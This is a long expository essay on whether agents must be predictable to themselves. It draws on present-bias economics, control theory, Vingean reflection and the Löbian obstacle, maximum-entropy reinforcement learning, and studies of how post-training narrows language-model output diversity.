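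White does agree with part of the objection, though. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, reasons that he will betray his friend's secret sooner or later, so he may as well do it now and amuse the people he is with. His forecast may be accurate, and telling may have the higher expected value. But Pierre is using his unreliability as an excuse to get something he would otherwise have to forgo.

White therefore holds that a reason cannot justify settling for the second-best plan if it also favours that plan over the best one. Sparing a mother's feelings can count, because the best plan, a kind phone call, would spare them too. Amusing the company cannot, because the best plan in that case, keeping the secret, would rule it out.

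Suppose the professor is also invited to a seaside conference, worth 2 points, which he can attend only if he declines the review. His chance of writing the review is 70%, so accepting is worth 7 points. Declining is worth 8, with 6 for the other review and 2 for the trip, so on an ordinary calculation he should decline. But the trip is also a reason to decline rather than follow the best plan, so White would leave it out. Declining is then worth only 6, and the professor should accept. If his chance of writing the review were only 50%, accepting would be worth 5 and he could decline on either calculation.

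People can also make themselves more reliable. White describes Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably start again, and having the pack would then save her $10. If the chance of a relapse is 80%, throwing the pack away costs her $8 on average. If quitting is worth $5,000 to her, she should throw it away as long as this raises her chance of success by more than 0.16 percentage points. White suspects that Patty's reasoning would be wrong even if the numbers favored keeping the pack, but is unsure whether this calls for a further rule.

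Pierre predicts his own behavior perfectly because he acts on his prediction at once, which makes it true. An agent can therefore become more predictable to itself by giving up on its goals.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The professor's trouble might be that his preferences change as the work gets closer. Economists often describe this with present bias, an extra preference for whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, trace the usual model to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968, which built on a more general study of changing preferences by Strotz in 1956. At time $t$, the person values a stream of benefits $u$ as

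$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u_{t+k}$$

where $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because it imitates a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

With $\beta$ at 0.8 and $\delta$ at 1, a person prefers $10 today to $12 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $12 is worth only $9.60 to them now. A year in advance, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for the $12, because both amounts are in the future and $\beta$ discounts them equally. They will change their mind when the day comes, which could not happen if $\beta$ were 1.

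A naive person does not foresee that their preferences will reverse, while a sophisticated person does and chooses the best plan that their later selves will carry out. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen added the resolute person, who adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it because they adopted it.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares naive and sophisticated people who have to do something exactly once. This example is modelled on one of theirs, with different numbers. The professor has four days to write a review. The effort loses him 4 points if he writes it on the first day, 6 on the second, 9 on the third and 14 on the last, as other work piles up. $\beta$ is ½ and $\delta$ is 1.

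If the professor is naive, he compares a cost of 4 today with a cost of 6 tomorrow, which feels like 3, so he puts the work off. He does the same the next day, when the choice is between 6 and 9, which feels like 4.5, and the day after that, when it is between 9 and 14, which feels like 7. Each time he expects to start the next morning, and he ends up doing the work on the fourth day, at a cost of 14.

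If he is sophisticated, he reasons backwards. On the third day he would wait, since 9 is more than half of 14. So on the second day he would be choosing between writing then, at 6, and writing on the last day, at 14, which would feel like 7. He would therefore write on the second day. On the first day he knows this, and tomorrow's 6 feels like 3, which is less than today's 4, so he waits a day and writes at 6. If he is resolute, he plans before the first day to write at once, and does so at 4.

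Now suppose he owns a bottle of wine that improves with age. It will give him 4 points of pleasure if he opens it in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and 14 in the fourth. The naive professor expects to wait for the 14, which feels like 7 until the fourth year. He waits through the first two years, when opening the wine would give him less than 7, but opens it in the third, when it gives him 9. The sophisticated professor knows that he would open it in the third year. In the second year he would therefore be choosing between 6 now and a 9 that feels like 4.5, and he would open it then. Knowing this, he opens it in the first year, because 4 now is better than a 6 that feels like 3.

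| | Cost of the review | Pleasure from the wine |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 14 (last day) | 9 (third year) |
| Sophisticated | 6 (second day) | 4 (first year) |
| Resolute | 4 (first day) | 14 (fourth year) |

The sophisticated professor forecasts himself perfectly in both cases. This leaves him 8 points better off on the review but 5 points worse off on the wine, because he expects to give in later and so has no reason to hold out now. O'Donoghue and Rabin found more generally that a small present bias can do serious harm only to naive people when the cost is immediate, and only to sophisticated people when the reward is immediate.

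A sophisticated person can also change the incentives of their later selves, which Strotz called precommitment. Suppose the professor leaves a deposit of 3 points with a colleague and will later forfeit it if he doesn't finish on the first day. Putting the work off then feels like half of 6 + 3, or 4.5, while writing immediately feels like 4, so he writes. The naive professor would see no need for the deposit, since he expects to write on the first day anyway.

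Resolute choice does best in both cases, but it is controversial. On the first day, writing feels worse to the professor than waiting, so a critic can ask why he should follow a plan he no longer prefers. McClennen answers that people who can keep to their plans do better by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step. Resolute people rely on being dependable, but they do not have to be certain of it. If the professor's resolve about the wine has a 10% chance of failing in each of the first three years, he can still expect about 11.9 points.

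### How well people forecast themselves

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measured how well people foresee their own present bias. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate.

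Participants wanted to do 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was on any future date, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.83. They understood at most 24% of this bias, so they expected their later selves to have a $\beta$ of about 0.96 or higher. At a given wage per task, present bias therefore cost them 10–12% of their earnings, judged by what they wanted in advance. How they felt at the time also affected their choices, since they chose 4–12% fewer tasks if they had just finished a batch of work than if they had not yet started.

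Present bias may not be the only cause of such choices. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that were equally hard to calculate but involved no delay. Their results suggest that complexity alone would lead people to make hyperbolic choices, even if they discounted the future consistently.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found more self-knowledge over a shorter period. In their three-day online experiment, 80 participants chose how many jobs to do at each wage, from 3 to 13, with each job taking more work than the last. About 87% of their predictions were within two jobs of what they later chose. The estimates of $\beta$ for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, and participants expected values between 0.80 and 0.88, but the gap was not statistically significant. Predicting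 a day ahead may be easier than predicting a week ahead.

Paying participants for accurate predictions creates a problem in these experiments that Velleman would recognize. Participants can earn the money by making their predictions come true, or can deliberately predict a lot of work to motivate themselves to do it later. Cerrone and colleagues therefore offered only 20p for an accurate prediction.

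People can be better at predicting others than themselves, as Lloyd's wife was with his lunch orders. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2016) anonymously surveyed 57 students on an accounting course about when they, their classmates or both would submit their choice of a company to analyse. Submitting early was best because no two students could have the same company. On average, the students expected to submit 22 days before the deadline and thought their classmates would submit 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. In a separate laboratory experiment, participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when the work was immediate rather than later. They expected a reduction of about 1.4 rounds in other people and almost none in themselves.

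The students' forecasts of their own behaviour were therefore wrong by about two weeks on average. About three-quarters of the class still met the deadline, which was more than two months away when they made the forecasts.

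## Plans that succeed although actions are unpredictable

Most of the accounting students met their deadline despite misjudging their own timing, because the deadline allowed many different submission dates. Plans can succeed even when the agent takes actions it could not have predicted at all. This happens for several reasons, some of which count against Li and colleagues' claim more than others.

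### Equivalent routes

Suppose someone walking across a town comes to 50 forks. At each fork, both branches take the same time and meet again before the next one. If the walker chooses each branch by tossing a coin, there are $2^{50}$ (about 1.1 quadrillion) equally likely routes. Before setting out, the walker has 50 bits of uncertainty about the route but is certain of arriving. The combination lock could also require 50 actions, but only one sequence opened it.

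Since the branches are equally good, the walker could become perfectly predictable and would gain nothing by it.

The branches don't have to be equal. Suppose one branch at each fork takes a minute longer and the walker can't tell which. The total delay could be anything from 0 to 50 minutes, but it averages 25 and is rarely far from that. A walker who allows 40 minutes for delays will be late roughly once in 350,000 walks. The entropy of the delay is only 3.9 bits, because many routes produce the same total delay. If the walker learned to recognize the shorter branches, always taking them would save 25 minutes on average. That would be a good reason to stop tossing coins, but one unrelated to how far away the destination is.

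Trained language models also seem to vary in this way. When Li and colleagues sampled many answers to the same prompt, they found that the answers shared long phrases and differed mostly in the text between them. To write such an answer, a model has to be able to reach the next shared phrase from whatever wording it happened to choose.

### Correcting for disturbances

The walker could have learned the route by tossing all 50 coins before leaving. But when the environment keeps disturbing the agent, fixing the actions in advance makes the result worse.

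Suppose that a boat should follow a straight line, but at every step the current pushes it one metre to the left or right with equal probability. After each push, the helmsman looks at the boat's position and steers back some share $k$ of the distance to the line. If $x_t$ is the position after push $t$ and $w_{t+1}$ is the next push, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + w_{t+1}$$

Each push has a variance of 1. If the helmsman never corrects, the pushes add up, and after 100 of them the variance of the position is 100, so the boat is typically about 10 metres off. No fixed list of steering commands can reduce this variance, because adding known amounts to the position shifts only its average. If the helmsman fully corrects each push, only the latest one remains, and the variance stays at 1.

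| Share of the distance corrected | Variance of the position after 100 pushes | Variance of a late correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.05 |
| Half | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

The boat's position becomes more predictable as the steering becomes less predictable. A helmsman who corrects fully always steers one metre against the last push, so each of the 99 corrections between the pushes has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand. Self-knowledge would not reduce that uncertainty, because it comes entirely from the current.

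The corrections work only because they depend on what the helmsman sees, and that dependence also makes them hard to predict. Steering one metre left or right at random, without looking, would be just as hard to predict, but would raise the variance after 100 pushes to 199. The agent's own randomness does harm, though feedback limits it. If each full correction were also off by a metre in a random direction, the variance would be 2 however long the trip, since each correction also removes the previous error.

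W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, stated the general principle in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns a disturbance $D$, a regulator's response $R$ and an outcome $E$. It assumes that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

$$H(E) \;\ge\; H(E \mid R) \;=\; H(D \mid R) \;=\; H(D) - I(D;R)$$

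The inequality holds because learning the response can't increase uncertainty about the outcome on average. The next step holds because, once the response is fixed, the outcome determines the disturbance and vice versa. So the response can reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most the information it carries about the disturbance.

For example, suppose something turns an eight-position dial by 0 to 7 notches, all equally likely, which is 3 bits of disturbance. An agent that sees how far the dial turned and can turn it back by any amount will always return it to zero. If the agent can only leave the dial alone or turn it back four notches, it can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain. An agent that picks one of the eight corrections without seeing the disturbance removes no uncertainty, because its response carries no information about the disturbance.

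The law does not apply where the environment absorbs disturbances by itself, and an agent can sometimes choose such an environment. A helmsman who takes the canal instead of the river, for example, has little to correct. But an agent that can't avoid disturbances and needs a precise result has to take actions it could not have listed in advance. Li and colleagues' claim, read literally, is false for such an agent. The models they studied wrote text without tools and so faced no disturbances, whereas a coding agent that runs its tests and responds to the errors is more like a helmsman on the river.

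### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The helmsman knows how to respond to each push and only needs to see which way it goes. In other cases, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't work out the right action because the problem is too hard.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what a weak chess player believes when they believe that Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would predict either player's next move by naming the best move they could find, so their prediction would be the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change which moves they predict, but it does make them more confident that he will win.

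Suppose the weak player sees three equally likely candidates for each of Kasparov's 40 moves, and gives Kasparov a 90% chance of winning, 8% of drawing and 2% of losing. The weak player's uncertainty is then 63 bits for the moves and 0.54 bits for the result.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure enough of arriving to get into the car. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there, but he doesn't need a map or even to know where the drive starts.

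One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Others replied that you can explain where the pinball ends up by how it moves at each point, without mentioning a goal. If something blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, while a driver who finds a road closed takes another road to the same airport. Another reader compared the driver to a thermostat, whose setting lets you predict the temperature of a room but not when the heating will come on.

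The friend may know every turn in advance, though. Yudkowsky's examples show that one person can rely on another whose actions they can't predict, while Li and colleagues' claim is about an agent relying on itself. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example that connects the two, in which a chess player is deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't foresee what the extra minute will bring, but would only spend it thinking because they expect those thoughts to be aimed at winning.

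Suppose the player has found a move that wins 60% of the time. With another minute of thought, the player has a 30% chance of finding a move that wins 80% of the time, but using that time lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. Thinking for the extra minute therefore raises the player's chance of winning from 60% to 65%. Thinking is worthwhile only for someone who does not yet know what they will conclude, because a player who could predict which move the extra minute would produce could play it immediately and save the time.

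### Trusting a more capable successor

If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move in every position, you could play chess at least as well by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses this example to argue that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, at least where perfect play is out of reach. The better we think a chess program is, the surer we are that it will win, even though we become less sure of its next move.

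A reader pointed out that a person could in theory predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. This is true, but it would take far too long, so the principle is about limited time and computing power, like the case of the slow planner. The principle also allows some moves to be predictable. For example, a beginner can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen.

The principle matters for agents that improve themselves or build other agents. In *Vingean Reflection* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that such an agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. They also argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect this limit.

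The reason is that the usual model works backwards from the end, as in the trip example. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that an agent using this method would evaluate a successor by checking what the successor would do in every scenario, which rules out a smarter successor. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about an agent's own future. An agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs can deduce its later self's exact policy from the fact that its later self will act rationally. A real agent can believe that its later self will act rationally without being able to work out that policy. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without fully planning its later ones, and suggests that any agent with limited computing power must be Vingean.

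Such an agent should instead know what the later agent is trying to achieve and that it reasons well enough to achieve it, which is similar to what the airport passenger knew. Deep Blue's programmers had this kind of knowledge. According to Arbital, they had studied how the program searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively.

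It is surprisingly hard to prove that a successor deserves this trust. Suppose an agent acts only after proving the action safe, and its successor does the same using the same logic. To approve the successor without knowing its actions, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, which also explains why the earlier agent took $5 instead of $10, a logic that could prove this for every action could also prove every action safe, even the dangerous ones. According to *Open Problems*, it therefore seems impossible for such an agent to trust its later selves without predicting their specific actions. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It is the closest result in this literature to a proof of Li and colleagues' claim, though it applies only to agents that demand proof.

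An agent that trusts its later self without good reason faces a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't mind when. Each day it reasons that its later self has the same goal and will see to it, so it doesn't need to press the button today. The later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Unlike the professor with his review, this agent has no present bias. It confidently predicts that the button will be pressed but never does anything to make that happen.

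Trusting an earlier self can be just as hard. In another example from *Open Problems*, an agent proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook. A week later, it can infer from the note that it proved the statement, but the same theorem prevents it from concluding that the statement is true. The note-reader in the earlier example avoided this problem by simply believing its list.

*Open Problems* describes designs that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, though nobody regards them as the final answer. Reflective oracles, which earlier made self-prediction consistent, would not help here. The forum post *Seeking Collaborators* explains that they let an agent foresee everything its successor will do, which makes the successor easy to trust.

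Agents that rely on probabilities may find it easier to trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. The earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, however, reported that many such obstacles carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. In either case, the difficulty is in justifying the trust. An agent that settles for good evidence, as Deep Blue's programmers did, can rely on a successor without predicting its actions.

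### When the best choice is random

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal them together. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. An agent that wants the coins to differ and shows heads with probability $p$ will lose $|2p-1|$ points per round on average to an opponent who knows $p$. At 60% heads, it loses 0.2 points per round, and it breaks even only at 50%. It also has to avoid patterns, because if it strictly alternated, it would lose every round to an opponent who noticed, even though it showed heads half the time.

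Matching pennies only rewards an agent for being unpredictable to its opponent. An agent could toss a coin 100 times the night before and memorize the results. It would then know all its actions in advance, while its opponent would still face 1 bit of uncertainty per round. The game is therefore not a counterexample to Li and colleagues' claim, although memorizing the tosses has no benefit and an opponent might get hold of the list. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a framework in which an AI system models itself partly to keep other agents from predicting it.

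The absent-minded driver is a better counterexample. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). The driver is going home at night on a motorway with two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

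Since he can't tell the exits apart, any fixed rule makes him do the same thing at both. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at $p = 2/3$. He then gets home only two times in nine, but with any fixed rule he never would.

Unlike the player of matching pennies, he can't prepare a useful list. If he tossed once before leaving and did the same thing at both exits, he would get the payoff of one of the fixed rules. A list with a separate entry for each exit would help only if he knew which exit he had reached, and then he could drive home and get 4 without it. He therefore has to make a new random choice at each exit, with 0.92 bits of uncertainty each time.

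He does need to know his own odds. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry (1997) explained in *The Absent-Minded Driver* how he should reason when he reaches an exit. If his policy is to continue two-thirds of the time, he passes the first exit on every trip and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so the chance that he is at the first is 3/5. If he is, continuing is worth 2 on average, given what he will probably do at the second exit, and turning off is worth 0. If he is at the second exit, continuing is worth 1 and turning off is worth 4. His expected payoffs are

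$$\tfrac{3}{5}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 1 = \tfrac{8}{5} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{3}{5}\times 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 4 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his policy. He couldn't do this calculation without knowing his policy, but he still can't say what he will do at either exit.

The driver gains from randomness only because he can't tell where he is. In a Markov decision process whose state the agent can always see, at least one deterministic policy is optimal. A driver with a good memory or satellite navigation would therefore gain nothing by flipping a coin.

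### Training that rewards randomness

Some training methods deliberately encourage random actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for action entropy to the reward at every step, so the agent tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_t r_t + \alpha\, H\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Researchers usually measure this entropy with natural logarithms, so a fair coin toss counts as 0.69 instead of 1. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action, including later bonuses. If the last step of a task offers two actions worth 10 and 9 points and $\alpha$ is 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time.

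The bonus also affects where the agent goes. Suppose a narrow ledge leads to 10 points but has only one safe action at each of ten steps, while an open field leads to 9 points and always offers two equally good actions. The agent can collect a bonus of 6.9$\alpha$ in the field and almost nothing on the ledge, so it prefers the field if $\alpha$ is above 0.14. Like the trained models that Li and colleagues describe, this agent stays away from states where its own randomness makes planning difficult. But it does so by moving to states where acting randomly does little harm, and its actions remain unpredictable.

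*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this kind of training also protects the agent against certain changes in its rewards or environment. A policy that scores well with the entropy bonus is guaranteed a minimum reward even if an adversary chooses the changes, as long as they stay within limits the theorem specifies. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The arm trained without the bonus kept pushing the puck into the obstacle, while the arm trained with the bonus often got the puck around it.

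If two roads are equally good, an agent that always takes the same one will fail if that road closes, while an agent that tosses a coin will still arrive half the time. An agent that could see the closure and switch roads would do better than either, so choosing at random partly substitutes for feedback.

Randomness may also be more useful during training than afterwards. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm of this type, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues reported that trained agents scored better when they took the average action of their policy instead of drawing one at random. The success of these methods shows that an agent can learn to reach a goal without minimizing action entropy, but it doesn't show that the trained agent benefits from acting at random.

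### When variation does harm

Variation does harm if a later step has to match an earlier one and the agent can't check what it did. Suppose an agent creates a database and picks one of four equally good names for a column, then later has to write ten queries that use the name. If it can read the database, the queries will always match, even though the name had 2 bits of uncertainty beforehand. If it can't read the database and picks a name at random for every query, all ten will match about once in a million attempts. An agent that always uses the same name needs no record. Copies of an agent that work on different parts of a project without seeing each other's work face the same problem, and a shared habit of choosing the same names can take the place of communication.

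Errors that the agent can't undo are also dangerous, especially if it can't see them coming. Suppose rocks lie three metres to either side of the boat's line. A helmsman who corrects after every push never gets near them. In fog that lifts only after every tenth push, the boat has a 68% chance of hitting the rocks before the helmsman's first look. Without the rocks, the fog would matter much less, because the variance would reach 10 before each look and a single correction would then bring the boat back.

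Defenders of the claim can reply that few long tasks are as forgiving as the walk across town, because real projects are full of such steps. A company can't unsend an email, a builder can't easily move a foundation once the concrete has set, and people who join a project halfway through often don't know why their predecessors did what they did. If 1% of steps are like this, a task with 500 steps will contain five of them on average, and there is less than a 1% chance that it contains none.

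As with the key tokens in a long text, this gives an agent good reason to be dependable at those five steps, and perhaps to prefer plans with fewer such steps, but not to be predictable at the other 495. Even at the critical steps, the right action may depend on what the agent finds when it gets there. A surgeon can't undo a cut and may not know where to make it until the operation. The patient needs the surgeon to cut in the right place once it is visible, whether or not the surgeon could have named that place the day before.

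## Why trained language models produce a narrower range of outputs

Li and colleagues found in their experiments that language models write with less variety after developers train them as assistants. To explain this, they proposed that agents need to be predictable to themselves. Later studies found the same loss of variety in newer models. But several processes that involve no planning would also cause it, and some operate even when a task consists of a single choice.

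### What the 2024 experiments measured

The experiments compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with assistants built from them using RLHF. The researchers first measured how well each model predicted text by other writers, using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average log loss in bits. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The texts came from nine collections, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with chatbots. The RLHF models predicted these texts less well than the base models did, even the conversations, which resemble what RLHF trains models to write. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

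A model can have a high perplexity just because it is overconfident, even if it ranks the possible tokens in the right order. The Shannon Game avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities and counting how many wrong guesses a model ranks above the right one. When the models had to predict the last word of a story passage, RLHF raised the average number of guesses from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version, so it had changed the ranking too.

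When the RLHF models continued text they had written, their top-ranked token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the base models. On human text, their predictions were no more confident than the base models' predictions, and by one measure slightly less confident.

Li and colleagues describe the RLHF models as better at predicting themselves, but this result only shows that they are less random. When software samples tokens from a model's probabilities, those probabilities are automatically the correct forecast of the next token, though nucleus sampling makes them slightly wrong by removing unlikely tokens. A base model that gives its top token 60% and picks it 60% of the time has no self-model error one step ahead, like the coin-tosser who knew the odds exactly. The same is true of an RLHF model that gives its top token 90% and picks it 90% of the time.

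The researchers also trained linear classifiers on activations from a late layer of the smaller Llama 2 models to identify tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The classifiers did better on the RLHF model's text, which the researchers attribute to that text being more predictable. Three tokens is also too short a distance to distinguish a plan for a whole answer from the rest of a familiar phrase.

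The best evidence of structure across a whole answer came from collecting 100 answers from each model to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. The researchers then aligned the answers with MAFFT, software that biologists use to align protein and DNA sequences, and looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same place in at least 20% of the answers. When an RLHF model compared Python with JavaScript, nearly all its answers contained the same anchor spans in the same order, with varying text in between. The base models' answers had no such structure.

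The researchers restricted the base models' sampling more tightly so that both kinds of model used a similar proportion of distinct phrases. The RLHF answers still overlapped far more, so lower overall variety does not explain the difference. A model following an outline would be expected to produce this overlap. But the overlap was greatest at the beginning and the end, and an assistant that habitually restates the question and closes with a summary would also produce that pattern, without planning the middle.

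Llama 2 dates from 2023 and OLMo from early 2024, and neither had the training in long reasoning and tool use that many current models receive.

### How many ways a text can continue

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extended the measurements to Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen models. (Holtzman also worked on the 2024 paper.) They measured the branching factor, the effective number of ways a text can continue at each step. For texts of $N$ tokens with a total entropy of $H$ bits, it is

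$$B = 2^{H/N}$$

A model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2, and a deterministic one has a branching factor of 1.

The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the models after post-training. At the start of an answer, the difference could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. Over 100 tokens, even a branching factor of 1.2 amounts to 26 bits, or about 83 million equally likely texts, so a model with this branching factor could not predict exactly what it would write.

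The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on. This happened in base models too, and even after prompts made of random characters, where there was nothing to plan, so the fall is not necessarily a sign that the model was settling into a plan. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first part of a text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. They conclude that the branching factor falls because the model keeps conditioning on what it has already written. Post-training lowers the branching factor from the start and makes it drop faster early on.

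Unexpected news also raised the branching factor. The researchers gave models a task and a half-finished plan, followed by a message from the environment. The branching factor of the next step was higher when the message upset part of the plan than when it reported that everything was going as expected. The increase was smaller in models with heavier post-training. This could mean that these models were better at choosing the next step or that they made less use of the news, and the branching factor cannot distinguish the two.

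Narrower models also lose less accuracy when sampling becomes more random. On science and mathematics questions that required written reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 78.0% with cautious sampling and 63.5% with unrestricted sampling. The post-trained version scored 78.5% and 75.9%. Random tokens seem to spoil chains of reasoning, as Li and colleagues would expect. But a user could protect the base model almost as well by sampling cautiously, without any training.

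In another experiment, the researchers kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of a model's answers and sampled the rest again. Accuracy dropped sharply, and they suggest that the model had committed to a particular line of reasoning. The result is hard to interpret because, with the same settings, resampling the rest of a model's own answer gives the same distribution of answers as sampling the whole answer at once, so accuracy should not change on average. The drop must come from some other difference between the two conditions, such as which answers the openings came from.

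### Similar answers from different models

Models from different companies also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scored how similar these were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

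Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the ideas were separated. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. This leaves some similarity to explain, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

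Neither study reports how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be repeating a common human choice.

Similarity between models is weak evidence that agents must be predictable to themselves. Two agents could predict their own later actions equally well while using entirely different anchor spans. The similarity points instead to shared causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote.

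### Entropy during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, researchers can measure entropy while it is falling. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they found that it dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened. Cui and colleagues started from 11 open models in four families and used three training algorithms, without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. The relation between entropy $H$ and the test score $R$ fitted the formula

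$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. As the entropy approaches zero, the score approaches a ceiling of $b-a$.

The formula's relation between entropy and performance changed when the researchers changed the algorithm, so a model may not have to become more predictable to improve. Their KL-Cov method adds a penalty that limits changes to the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the researchers' guide to reproducing the work with the verl training software, this kept entropy more than ten times as high as the standard method did. That may still be little in absolute terms, because standard training had brought entropy close to zero. The less predictable model still performed better, with a 32-billion-parameter model averaging 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 45.8 with standard training.

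Averages over all tokens also don't show where the uncertainty is. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had almost no entropy, and these were typically word endings, fragments of code or parts of formulas. Only 20% were about as uncertain as a coin toss, or more uncertain. These included words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", which often determine where the reasoning goes next. The researchers call these high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

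Reducing the temperature at the forking tokens lowered the model's scores much more than reducing it elsewhere. The model also tolerated a higher temperature far better at the forks than at the other tokens, where it could produce nonsense. In these problems, randomness helped at the tokens that decided the direction of the reasoning. *Beyond Exponential Decay* would suggest the opposite, because it proposed that a few key tokens decide whether a long text succeeds, and randomness would be most dangerous at those tokens. A mathematics problem often has several routes to the answer, and a model can abandon a bad one, whereas each digit of the combination lock had only one right value. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found that models tend to check and correct their work where entropy is high, so reducing entropy there might make them less able to recover from mistakes.

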